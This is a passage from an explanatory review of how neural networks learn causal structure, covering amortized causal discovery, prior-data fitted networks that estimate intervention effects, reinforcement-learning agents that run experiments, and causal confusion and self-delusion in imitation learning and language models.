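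Ke and colleagues compared CSIvA with other methods on three standard networks from medicine and biology. GES is a classical search method from 2002, and ENCO is a neural method from 2021 that fits each dataset separately. The table shows how many arrows each method got wrong, and includes SDI's results for two of the networks.

| | Asia (8 variables) | Sachs (11 variables) | Child (20 variables) |
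|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting no arrows | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| GES | 4 | 19 | 33 |
| ENCO | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| SDI | 0 | 6 | no result |
| CSIvA | 3 | 5 | 10 |

CSIvA did better than the methods it was compared with, although SDI had made no errors on Asia three years earlier. The two aren't directly comparable, because SDI could keep drawing fresh data from the system as it trained. The graphs in these tests came from published models of real subjects, but the researchers generated the data from those models instead of using measurements, so Ke and colleagues' term "sim-to-real" overstates how realistic the tests were.

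In *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method called AVICI and deliberately tested it on systems unlike those it was trained on. The test systems had new types of graph, equations with unfamiliar settings and different random noise. Each had 30 variables and 1,000 records. The scores below combine the share of predicted arrows that were real with the share of real arrows that the method found, with 1 being perfect.

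| Type of system | AVICI, observations only | Best other method | AVICI, with interventions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Nonlinear equations | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Simulated gene activity | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

AVICI's lead was widest on nonlinear systems with interventions. For gene activity with interventions, it scored more than three times as high as the best other method, which found almost nothing. Without interventions, it scored zero on the same kind of data, although it still ranked possible arrows better than chance. Lorch and colleagues assumed no hidden confounders. They acknowledge that AVICI has no theoretical guarantee, whereas some classical methods are provably correct given unlimited data and certain assumptions.

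### Predicting effects without drawing a graph

A doctor may want to know only whether a drug works, not the whole causal graph. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate the effect of an intervention directly from a table of observations. It is a prior-data fitted network, a type that learns from simulated datasets and then makes predictions about a new dataset in one pass, without changing its weights. The "prior" is the range of systems that the simulator can generate. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) uses its title as the name for networks of this type that learn to estimate causal quantities.

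Applied to the exercise example, training works as follows:

1. The simulator invents a world in which age, exercise, health and perhaps other variables affect one another in some random way.
2. It generates observations of people who exercise or not for the usual reasons in that world.
3. It generates more people, records their characteristics, makes each of them exercise or not regardless of those reasons, and records their health.
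4. The network reads the observations, the characteristics of one of the new people and the exercise setting, and predicts that person's health.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to the error, and the process starts again with another world.

After training on millions of simulated worlds, the network can use real observations to predict what an intervention would do. This makes causal inference a prediction problem, because the network is trained to predict the results of interventions. It doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the real observations still don't determine the answer on their own. The network also relies on what was typical in the simulated worlds.

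Robertson and colleagues prove that this training brings the network's predictions as close as possible to the true results of interventions, on average across the simulated worlds. They note that the proof does not mean the network can estimate every causal effect. Do-PFN is small, with 7.3 million weights, and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card. The researchers tested it on more than 1,000 simulated datasets from six kinds of graph, including some with hidden variables. It was about as accurate as methods that received the true graph, and significantly more accurate than standard methods that didn't. When the data could not determine an effect, its predictions were appropriately uncertain.

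CausalPFN, another 2025 network, also learns from simulated worlds in which each person's outcome is known both with and without treatment. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports that CausalPFN has 18.8 million weights and processes a dataset in about 0.03 seconds. This speed is appealing because an analyst might take days to choose a graph, select a method and fit it.

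### When reality differs from the simulations

These networks can fail when a real system is unlike the simulated ones. Lorch and colleagues measured this for AVICI on nonlinear systems, using a score that equals 1 if the network ranks every real arrow above every false one. The score was 0.97 on new systems from the training simulator and 0.65 when the graphs, equations and noise all differed. The score hardly fell for linear systems. The altered systems were also simulated, so real data could differ even more from the training conditions.

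A bad simulator can also cause errors that more data won't correct. In the earlier coin example, setting X to 1 gives Y a 0.5 chance of being 1 if one coin sets both variables, and a chance of 1 if X sets Y. Suppose the simulator produces both kinds of system equally often. A perfectly trained network will then predict 0.75, which is wrong in both cases. If X sets Y in nine out of ten simulated systems, it will predict 0.95. A billion records of X and Y would not change either prediction. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) analyses a related distortion, a confounding bias that comes from the network's built-in assumptions.

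A network could at least report its uncertainty. Do-PFN predicts a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities, so *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) is too harsh when it claims that all existing causal networks of this type give a single estimate with no sign of whether to trust it. But the criticism is partly fair for yes-or-no outcomes. In the coin example, Do-PFN's kind of output would be 0.75, the same as if the chance really were 0.75. CausalPFN instead gives a distribution over the average outcome, so a network with that kind of output could put half its weight on 0.5 and half on 1, provided that its simulator had included both kinds of system.

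*Causal Foundation Models* reports that specialized causal networks do better than general table-prediction networks used off the shelf. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) tested the specialized networks against a stronger alternative, in which a person combines a general network with a standard statistical procedure. The table gives average errors for two kinds of problem. In back-door problems, adjusting for recorded variables is enough, as with age in the exercise example. In front-door problems, the records lack a confounder but include an intermediate step that carries the whole effect. An example would be records that left out age but included fitness, if exercise helped the heart only by improving fitness.

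| | Back-door, default | Back-door, severe | Front-door, default | Front-door, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Do-PFN | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| General network with a back-door recipe | 0.14 | 0.29 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Network with the front-door formula | not applicable | not applicable | 0.23 | 0.29 |

CausalPFN was fairly accurate on easy back-door problems but poor on front-door ones. Do-PFN's errors barely changed with the kind of problem or its difficulty, but they were never small. The lowest errors came from ordinary predictive networks whose users had, in effect, supplied the correct causal assumptions. As of September 2026, a person who knows the right assumptions can still do better by stating them than by relying on a network to infer them from the data.

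### What people supplied and what the networks learned

A deep structural causal model reasons with an explicit causal model, but a person drew its graph. Its success on the digits is good evidence that networks can learn complicated equations and use them for counterfactuals. Because the graph already specified that thickness affects brightness, that success is no evidence that a network can discover this relationship.

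Nobody programmed the adjustment formula into Do-PFN, but it learned to estimate effects from unfamiliar tables through gradient descent on simulations. Pearl's objection to curve fitting doesn't cover this training, because the simulated interventions provide information that isn't in the observed data. The result counts against any general claim that gradient descent can't produce causal inference. It counts less against the prediction by Lake and colleagues, which was about relatively generic networks and concerned intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and compositionality. AVICI, another network trained on simulations, has a more specialized design that compares variables with each other and records with each other in alternating layers. When Lorch and colleagues removed either kind of comparison, its score on familiar nonlinear systems fell from 0.97 to 0.55 or less.

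The causal knowledge in these networks also came from people, though less directly than with a hand-drawn graph. The designers chose which kinds of graph, equation and noise the simulator would generate, and the simulator supplied the correct answer for each example. Lorch and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it may be easier to write assumptions into a simulator than into a method of inference. That is plausible for genes, which biologists already know how to simulate. It doesn't help with the subjects that Botvinick and colleagues mentioned, such as conversation or Japanese cuisine, for which nobody has a good simulator.

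It is also unclear whether Do-PFN forms anything like a causal graph internally. It outputs only the predicted outcome, and statistical shortcuts that worked across the simulated worlds could produce the same predictions.

People rarely have to infer causes from passive records, as Do-PFN does. Lange and Kording point out that someone who can act on the world can often try something and watch the result instead, which is much easier. A child who wonders whether a switch controls a lamp can flip the switch. SDI, CSIvA and AVICI can learn from the results of interventions, but none of them chooses which interventions to make.

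## Agents trained by trial and error to run experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network that chose its own interventions. They used a standard recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in the activity of its units, and trained it by model-free reinforcement learning. The network had no built-in notion of cause and, unlike CSIvA and AVICI, was not trained to reproduce correct causal graphs. Its only feedback was a score at the end of each puzzle. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, whose researchers had argued in 2017 that agents should learn their own models of the world.

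### The puzzle

Each puzzle is a system of five variables. Every pair of variables has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means neither directly causes the other. A variable's value is the weighted sum of its direct causes plus a random term, which is usually within 0.2 of zero. Five variables form ten pairs, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. The agent can't see one of the variables, which has no causes. This hidden variable is a confounder whenever it affects two or more of the others.

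The agent has five steps:

1. In each of the first four steps, it picks one of the four visible variables and then sees the values of all four. In the version with interventions, picking a variable sets it to 5.
2. After the fourth step, it learns which visible variable the environment is about to set to −5.
3. In the fifth step, the quiz, it picks a visible variable and receives that variable's value as its reward.

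Random picks in the quiz earn −1.25 on average, because one of the four variables is at −5 and the others average zero. An agent can earn about 0 just by avoiding the variable at −5, and an agent without memory learned to do this. To earn more, an agent has to work out how the intervention will affect the other variables.

Correlations can be misleading here. Suppose H is the hidden variable and, leaving out the random terms, A = H, B = −A and C = −A − B. The environment sets B to −5. If B had been −5 without intervention, A would have averaged about 3.3 and C about 1.7, so a player who knew all the correlations but not the causes would pick A. But setting B doesn't affect A, which stays near 0, while C rises to about 5. A player with the right causal model would pick C and earn about 5 points instead of about 0.

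Training took at least two million puzzles, after which the researchers froze the weights. For testing, they had held back 12 randomly chosen systems, along with every system that differed from one of these only in how the variables were numbered. This gave 408 test systems with no equivalent in the training set. They trained eight copies of each agent and averaged the results to limit the effect of any one lucky training run.

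### Three settings and three splits

In the first setting, the agent could only observe. When it picked a variable, it saw a case in which that variable happened to equal 5, with its usual causes still at work. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the agent with the best possible player that uses only correlations, which knew the exact joint distribution of the variables. The agent earned more reward than this player, by a margin very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00006).

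They then split the puzzles by whether the variable that was set in the quiz had a direct cause. If a variable has no direct cause, setting it to a value and seeing it take that value lead to the same predictions, so causal knowledge doesn't help. The agent beat the correlation-only player only when the variable had a direct cause.

In the second setting, the agent could intervene. Overall, it did only marginally better than the agent limited to observations (p = 0.06). But its advantage was clear (p = 0.00001) when a hidden confounder linked the variable that was set in the quiz to another variable, a situation where observations are generally not enough.

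The third setting tested counterfactuals. The quiz reused the random terms from the fourth step, so the agent had to work out what would have happened in that step under a different intervention. Suppose C and D would both average 5 in the quiz, but in the fourth step C was 0.1 higher than its causes implied and D was 0.1 lower. With the same random terms, C will be 5.1 and D will be 4.9. The agent in this setting earned more than the agent that only had interventions (p = 0.00002), and all of its advantage came from puzzles in which the random terms decided the best choice.

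The results for each kind of puzzle are better evidence than the averages. One trained agent might earn more reward than another because it had more informative data or a better memory, but either advantage should help in every kind of puzzle. Pearl's framework predicts where each extra kind of knowledge should help and where it should make no difference, and the gains followed that pattern. In the second setting, the effect did not show up in the average, which mixed confounded puzzles with others where interventions offered little advantage.

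The counterfactual result is the weakest of the three. If neither the old intervention nor the new one affects C or D, both keep their earlier values, and the agent can pick whichever was higher. Dasgupta and colleagues did not separate these cases from ones that require the agent to infer a random term.

In all three settings, agents that chose their own data earned significantly more reward than agents that picked variables at random. This is limited evidence of skill at designing experiments, because an agent could beat random choice by going through the variables in a fixed order, without adapting to the results. Four steps are just enough to pick each visible variable once, and four random picks cover all four only about 9% of the time.

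Like Do-PFN, the first agent could predict the effects of interventions from observations because it had learned during training what its systems had in common. One especially helpful regularity was that arrows ran only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. Dasgupta and colleagues don't mention shuffling the numbers, so the network could have learned the direction of every possible arrow during training. It would then have had only the weights to find in a new puzzle, which is much easier than causal discovery from scratch.

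Even so, the experiment is good evidence that reward alone can teach an ordinary network to distinguish setting a variable from seeing it. Dasgupta and colleagues found that the agents ranked in the same order with six variables, which allow about 14 million systems, and that interventions also helped in systems with squared terms. But these systems are still tiny. The agent was also given the variables, and each of its actions was already an intervention on one of them. A child looking at a light switch has to work out what the variables are and which actions change them.

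### From pixels and movements

Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, removed these two advantages one at a time, using the same kind of training.

The first task hid the variables in blurred images of three flashing spots. In one system, spot 1 set off spot 2, which set off spot 3. In the other, spot 1 set off both, but spot 3 flashed one step after spot 2. Both systems can produce the same flashes, so the agent can tell them apart only if something outside the system sets off a spot. For example, if only spot 2 is set off this way, spot 3 will follow in the first system but not in the second.

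The agent learned to name the right system after a few thousand trials when the images marked such disturbances in red. It needed about fifty thousand trials when the disturbances were unmarked. Without disturbances it never learned, which is reassuring because those images did not contain the answer.

The second task was an escape room on a five-by-five grid, with a button on each of three walls and a door in the fourth. Only one button opened the door, and the correct one changed from trial to trial. For 20 steps, the agent watched a white object bounce between the buttons. It then had ten steps to move a grey square to the correct button and on to the door, too few to try each button in turn. The agent had no "press the button" action, so it had to learn which movements amounted to an intervention. After about 200,000 trials, it usually got out.

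The agent used an event it had only watched to choose its own action. It was not copying the white object, which moved at random and, unlike the agent, could move diagonally. Lansdell regards this use of a watched event as a sign of human-like causal understanding, and cites a thought experiment about an ape that sees the wind shake fruit from a tree and then shakes the branch itself.

However, the escape room had no confounder. The door opened only because something had touched the right button, so an agent could succeed by going to whichever button the object was touching when the door opened, without distinguishing causes from correlations. The flashing spots did test that distinction, but with only two possible systems. Lansdell showed that this kind of training can work with pixels and ordinary movements, but did not repeat Dasgupta and colleagues' strongest test under those conditions.

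Other researchers gave up some generality to make learning faster. *Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks* (2019) kept the separate phases of gathering information and then using it, but had the agent build an explicit causal graph from images. After training on as few as 50 causal structures, the agent handled new ones well. This supports Lake and colleagues' view that explicit causal structure makes learning more efficient, even if a network can manage without it.

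### Explanations as a training signal

Reward alone was not enough in a richer environment. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, placed agents in simulated rooms with several objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. Some agents also had to predict a short explanation of why a choice was right or wrong. The explanations were used only as prediction targets during training, and the agents were tested without them.

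In one experiment, colour, shape and texture were perfectly confounded during training. The correct object was unique in all three, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest property to learn. Agents trained on explanations that mentioned only one property chose by that property more than 85% of the time, whichever property it was. The explanations added information that was missing from the rewards, much as a causal graph adds assumptions that are not in the data.

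In the most relevant experiment, each episode had four trials, and a single property, such as texture, determined the reward in all of them. In the first three trials, the agent could use a magic wand once to change an object's colour, shape or texture, and then choose an object. A correct choice earned one point. In the fourth trial, the wand stopped working, a different object was the odd one out for each property, and a correct choice earned ten points. This gave the agent a good reason to use the early trials to find out which property mattered.

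At the easy level, all the objects started out alike, so the agent could change one and then choose it. At the hard level, their properties came in pairs. If there were two red and two blue objects, turning one red object blue would leave the other red one unique, and the agent had to choose that one.

Agents failed to learn these tasks without explanations but succeeded at both levels when trained with them. The explanations had to refer to what the agent had just done, and unrelated sentences did not help. Giving agents the explanations as input, instead of training them to predict the explanations, did not help either.

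These explanations named the property that mattered, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape", so during training the agent learned from the right answer, as AVICI did. In the test, it had to discover the property through its own experiments. The failure with reward alone shows that Dasgupta and colleagues' success with that method did not carry over easily to a world of objects. It doesn't show that explanations are necessary, because Lampinen and colleagues say that reward alone might be enough with more data. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) later taught agents similar experiments from recordings of an expert, and explanations helped there too.

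A more recent experiment suggests why reward alone might fail. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The key can also fail by chance, so for a reliable lock the best policy is to switch to the hammer after two failures.

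The researchers controlled how often the models saw this switch before reinforcement learning began. Nine out of ten training runs with small groups of attempts learned the switch when it appeared in one in 23 such decisions. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one in 232 or less often, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. The models could not earn a reward for an action they almost never tried, while the key kept earning rewards. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 out of 20 runs learned a switch that had appeared in one in 232 decisions.

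The same problem may have affected the agents with the wand. An experiment leads to a reward only if the agent changes the right property, chooses the right object and uses the result several steps later, and an untrained agent would rarely do all this by chance. An explanation gives the agent something to learn from even when the agent fails. Nobody has tested this account on the wand tasks, but it fits Lampinen and colleagues' expectation that more data might be enough.

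### Larger systems and unfamiliar equations

Dasgupta and colleagues tested their agents on new graphs, but the equations always had the same form as in training. In *CORE*, Sauter, Botteghi and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the form changes. At each step, their agent intervened on a variable and could also add an arrow to its estimated graph or remove one. It earned a point for adding a correct arrow and lost a point for adding a wrong one. With four variables, the agent made about 0.5 errors per graph when it chose the interventions, compared with about 2.3 when they were random.

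The table shows the average number of errors for agents trained on linear equations. In the last column, the test equations also multiplied two causes together.

| Variables | Drawing no arrows | New graphs, linear equations | New graphs, equations with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

On the unfamiliar equations, the agents did no better than if they had drawn no arrows. Training agents on equations with products didn't solve the problem, because with four or five variables they failed even on those equations. Sauter and colleagues conclude that designers have to anticipate the kind of equation an agent will face. They also warn that hidden confounders might cause problems, although Dasgupta and colleagues' agents had handled one.

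The agent in *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Annadani, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) transferred better. It is a transformer trained to choose interventions, and it earned a larger reward when the resulting data helped AVICI predict more of the graph correctly. After ten interventions on systems of ten variables, AVICI got about 76 of the 100 entries in its table of possible arrows right, compared with about 72 after random interventions.

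The gain was modest, but it persisted when the researchers changed the type of graph, the equations and the noise. It shrank as they increased the number of variables to 30. On simulated gene activity, the trained policy also beat random choice for networks of the original size, but not for larger ones. Annadani and colleagues suspect that missing data caused this, since the simulator left out about 74% of the measurements, as real equipment does.

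The evidence on transfer is mixed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that deep reinforcement learning agents learned the causal structures they trained on but failed on others. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) describes another transformer that chooses interventions, but its synthetic test systems came from the same distribution as its training systems, so those tests don't measure transfer to unfamiliar equations.

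### Language models as experimenters

By 2026, researchers were also training language models to choose experiments. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) starts with a small language model already trained on text. At each step, the model proposes four interventions, such as setting a certain variable to 1.3. The program tries each one and measures how much the result improves a separate learner's estimates of the equations. The language model then learns to favor the best proposal over the worst.

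Cooper and Velasquez used comparisons because ordinary rewards shrink as the learner improves. The learner may gain a lot from an early experiment and almost nothing from an equally well-chosen later one. The average gain fell about 500-fold during training, but the ranking of the proposals stayed fairly stable. On a system of five variables, ACE's typical error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method of designing experiments and 2.08 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On 30 variables, its error was about a third of the error from random interventions.

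These improvements are large, but the problem is narrower because ACE is given the causal graph and only has to learn the equations. Trying four interventions to choose one would also be expensive in a real laboratory. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here, but this does not contradict Dasgupta and colleagues, who rewarded their agent for using what it had learned rather than for each gain in information.

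Dasgupta and colleagues' combination of meta-learning and reinforcement learning has also worked at larger scale. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) describes a 2023 DeepMind agent of this kind that adapted to complex new tasks about as quickly as people. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the method to a language model with four billion weights. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a short reflection after each failure. Training gave earlier attempts partial credit for later success, so the model could still be rewarded for a failed attempt that produced useful information.

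Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. The model also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. None of these tasks tests for confounding, so the gains show better exploration but not necessarily better causal reasoning. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents on randomly generated causal systems. Even strong agents had difficulty when they could learn only from interventions, and a major weakness was stopping too early.

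## Networks trained only on recorded data

The agents in the last section's main experiments could act and receive rewards during training. A language model instead starts by predicting text that people have already written, and developers often train robots and game-playing programs to imitate recordings of people. The simplest imitation method is behaviour cloning, in which gradient descent trains a network to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw at each moment. Once trained, the network takes whatever action it predicts the expert would take. It takes no actions during training, so it isn't obvious how it could learn what its own actions cause.

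### Copying the wrong cause

A network that imitates an expert may respond to cues that only accompany the expert's reasons for acting, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

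This rule looks good in the recordings. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 frames of video contain ten obstacles, each in view for ten frames, and that the driver brakes in exactly those 100 frames. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two frames per obstacle, the first frame with the obstacle and the first frame without it, so it is right in 98% of frames. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start. The network doesn't brake, so the light stays off, and the car hits the first obstacle.

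Testing the network on more recordings would not reveal the problem, because the light is correlated with braking in those too. The problem appears only when the network drives in place of the driver. In Pearl's notation, the network has learned P(brake | light), but driving requires P(brake | do(light)), the probability that the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on or off by hand.

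De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five standard control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the video games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks given the previous action needed many more recordings to do as well as networks without it, or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the other networks did, but scored fewer points when they played.

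They found a similar pattern in other researchers' results from a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although collision counts varied widely.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires more than recorded data. They trained a network that could use or ignore any combination of its inputs, let it act with different combinations, and kept the combination that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

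In the invented driving example, the recordings contain what the network needs to learn, because a network that braked for obstacles would make no errors. A better network or more data might therefore solve the problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour cloning can match the expert when there are no unobserved confounders. If there are unobserved confounders, it may not match the expert, however well the network predicts the expert's actions.

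### Experts who know more than the network

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what can go wrong when recordings leave out information that guided the recorded actions. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens that box. A network learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

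In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The network therefore learns to pick a box at random, and it also learns that a prize always follows. After picking box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half:

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5.

The location of the prize is a confounder, because it affects both the expert's choice and what is in the box. The expert's choice is evidence of the location, but the network is mistaken if it treats its own choice as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of mistake self-delusion.

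The mistake can reinforce itself over many steps. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert who knows which of several slot machines pays best, then had the model play 20 rounds without that knowledge. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, each choice made it more likely to pick the same machine in the next round. In one run, it played machine 3 nineteen times, though that machine paid out only five times. It settled on the best machine in one of three runs. When the model treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs.

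Language models face the same problem when they continue their own text. A person who writes "cheeseburgers are on the menu" has probably read the menu. If a language model produces that sentence by chance and then treats it like any other text, its later sentences will tend to agree with it, as if it were evidence about the menu. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues give this as one of two structural reasons why predictive models can fail when developers turn them into agents. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible if the rest of the text reveals the hidden facts, for example if the user has pasted in the menu.

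An expert could correct the mistake during training by telling the network what to do in each situation it reaches. A recording can't, because if the network opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording of another game in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events. In 2021, they described learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Developers now usually train language models further on their own outputs, which may reduce self-delusion, but such models no longer learn only from recordings.

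### Shorts, ice cream and sun

Some AI safety researchers have argued that causal confusion may persist no matter how much developers scale up training on fixed data. In their example, sunny weather leads people to wear shorts and to buy ice cream. The records list clothes and purchases but not the weather. Someone wearing shorts has a 90% chance of buying ice cream if it is sunny and a 25% chance if it isn't.

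Suppose the chance of ice cream is 0.9 on sunny days and 0.25 on other days. In one town, 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, so the chance of ice cream given shorts is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. In a greyer town, where only 20% of those days are sunny, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38. A network trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearing days from both towns will predict about 0.58, which is wrong for both. More records from the same towns won't help, and records from a third town will only change the average.

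The network would be an even worse guide to action. An ice cream seller who relied on the correlation might hand out free shorts, which would probably sell no extra ice cream and might even reduce sales, because people in shorts feel cooler. The researchers worry more broadly that developers train models on fixed data and then use them to choose actions, which create conditions that the data did not contain.

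The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the network sees only the shorts. If each record named the town, the network could make a separate prediction for each town. A network could also infer the weather from clues that ordinary text often contains, such as sunscreen or the month. When a critic raised this possibility, a defender of the argument replied that without labels or interventions, a network could never know that it had inferred the right hidden variables. Even if that is true, good guesses about the weather would make its predictions much better.

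Another critic argued that better compression would remove the confusion. A larger model can summarize its data more efficiently, and a direct link from shorts to ice cream is an inefficient summary because it needs so many exceptions. The true causes explain all the cases, so larger models should keep them. This is plausible, but training a model to predict accurately also rewards it for keeping the correlation, because shorts remain a useful clue to ice cream sales even for somebody who knows why the two go together. A model could therefore learn the true causes and still rely on the correlation when it acts.

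Others pointed out that text records experiments and explanations. Most people learned from books or teachers, rather than their own experiments, that the moon causes tides. A model that predicts scientific writing well would presumably have to learn many such facts, along with general lessons like "correlation is not causation". A sceptic in the discussion accepted that imitating this writing would require some causal reasoning, but doubted that models would reason robustly or use the knowledge internally. The proponents left open whether further training would remove the confusion or just teach a model new correlations.

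### Larger networks and more recordings

Video games provide some evidence on whether scale helps. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues at the company Player2 collected more than 8,300 hours of people playing over 40 games. They trained networks to predict the players' key presses and mouse movements from the screen and the players' earlier actions. At 20 frames per second, a player's actions usually stay the same from one frame to the next, so a network can predict quite well by repeating the last action and ignoring the screen.

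They first tested small networks on a version of the braking problem. The input shows whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on, along with three irrelevant random features. The researchers compared the two cases in which the obstacle and the light disagree:

c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light).

For example, a network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second scores log 9, or about 2.2. With the probabilities reversed, it would score −2.2. A perfect driver would have an infinite score. All the networks with nonlinear units learned approximately the right rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule would have been enough.

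Nobody can list the correct causes of every action in a real game, so Yue and colleagues used a rougher measure. They replaced about half of the images in a sequence with images from other scenes in the same game, left the earlier actions unchanged, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. A network that only repeated the last action would make the same predictions as before. They trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames. The change in predictions generally grew with the size of the network and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset (30 million frames).

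This is good evidence that the larger networks relied more on the screen, but weaker evidence that they found the right causes. The score counts any use of the images, so a network that braked because it saw a brake light on the screen could still score well. A higher score also doesn't always mean better play, since the score kept rising after networks had started to fit their training data too closely. The largest network had the best average results in two test games, but by small margins. It took 36.8 seconds to complete a lap in one, compared with 41.1 for the smallest, and scored 26.6 points in the other, compared with 25.3. A small part of the full dataset, less than 1%, came from people who watched a trained network play and took over when it got into trouble, so the data was not purely passive.

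Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found a similar problem when they trained networks on simulated robot-arm tasks, even with unlimited data. A program generated new, human-like demonstrations throughout training. Networks that also received the previous 24 time steps predicted the demonstrations better but could perform the task worse, as in the driving results from 2019.

Park and Levine offer two possible explanations. One is causal confusion, in which the network repeats its last action. The other is that a network with more inputs encounters more unfamiliar combinations of them. If causal confusion is the explanation, more data of the same kind is not enough. Yue and colleagues' recordings were both more numerous and more varied, and variety may have mattered more than quantity, but neither study separates their effects.

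### Learning to experiment from recordings

There is more direct support for the idea that a network can learn from records of experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert experimenter and then gave them new systems to investigate. Each puzzle had five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph and new strengths for the arrows. The expert solved it as follows:

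1. In the first five steps, the expert set each variable once, to either 4 or −4. The recording showed all the values before and after each change.
2. The puzzle then named one variable to make as large as possible.
3. The expert used the results of the experiments to choose the best intervention.

The networks learned only to predict the expert's actions. In every training puzzle, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. In the test puzzles, E depended mainly on D, and in the hardest ones, setting D was the best way to raise E. A network that had memorized which variables usually affect which would have failed. The networks also couldn't treat the variables as interchangeable, because each variable had its own fixed place in the input and its own actions.

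The networks earned close to the maximum reward on these tests. Their choices matched the best policy more often than any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had produced the highest value or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with the goal. The networks did much worse when the researchers removed the experiments from both training and testing, or replaced them with passive observation.

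The networks also generalized better when their recordings covered more graphs. The main training set contained 1,277 different graphs. Networks trained on 428 generalized less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly on new graphs. Networks trained on linear systems still earned more than 75% of the maximum reward on nonlinear ones.

In another version, a cue marked five of the ten variables as relevant, and the expert experimented only on those five. The networks learned to do the same, even for sets of variables that the expert had never investigated in the recordings.

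These puzzles are easier than full causal discovery. Before a network had to choose, it had tried every relevant variable and observed the effect on the goal, so it could do well by comparing those results without inferring every arrow in the graph. It still had to use an effect of D on E that appeared nowhere in its training data.

The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the recordings showed what happened after an expert set a variable. This is experimental data, even though the networks didn't run those experiments themselves. The recordings also didn't have to contain the graph of each new puzzle, because the networks learned a method from them and then collected the missing data with their own interventions.

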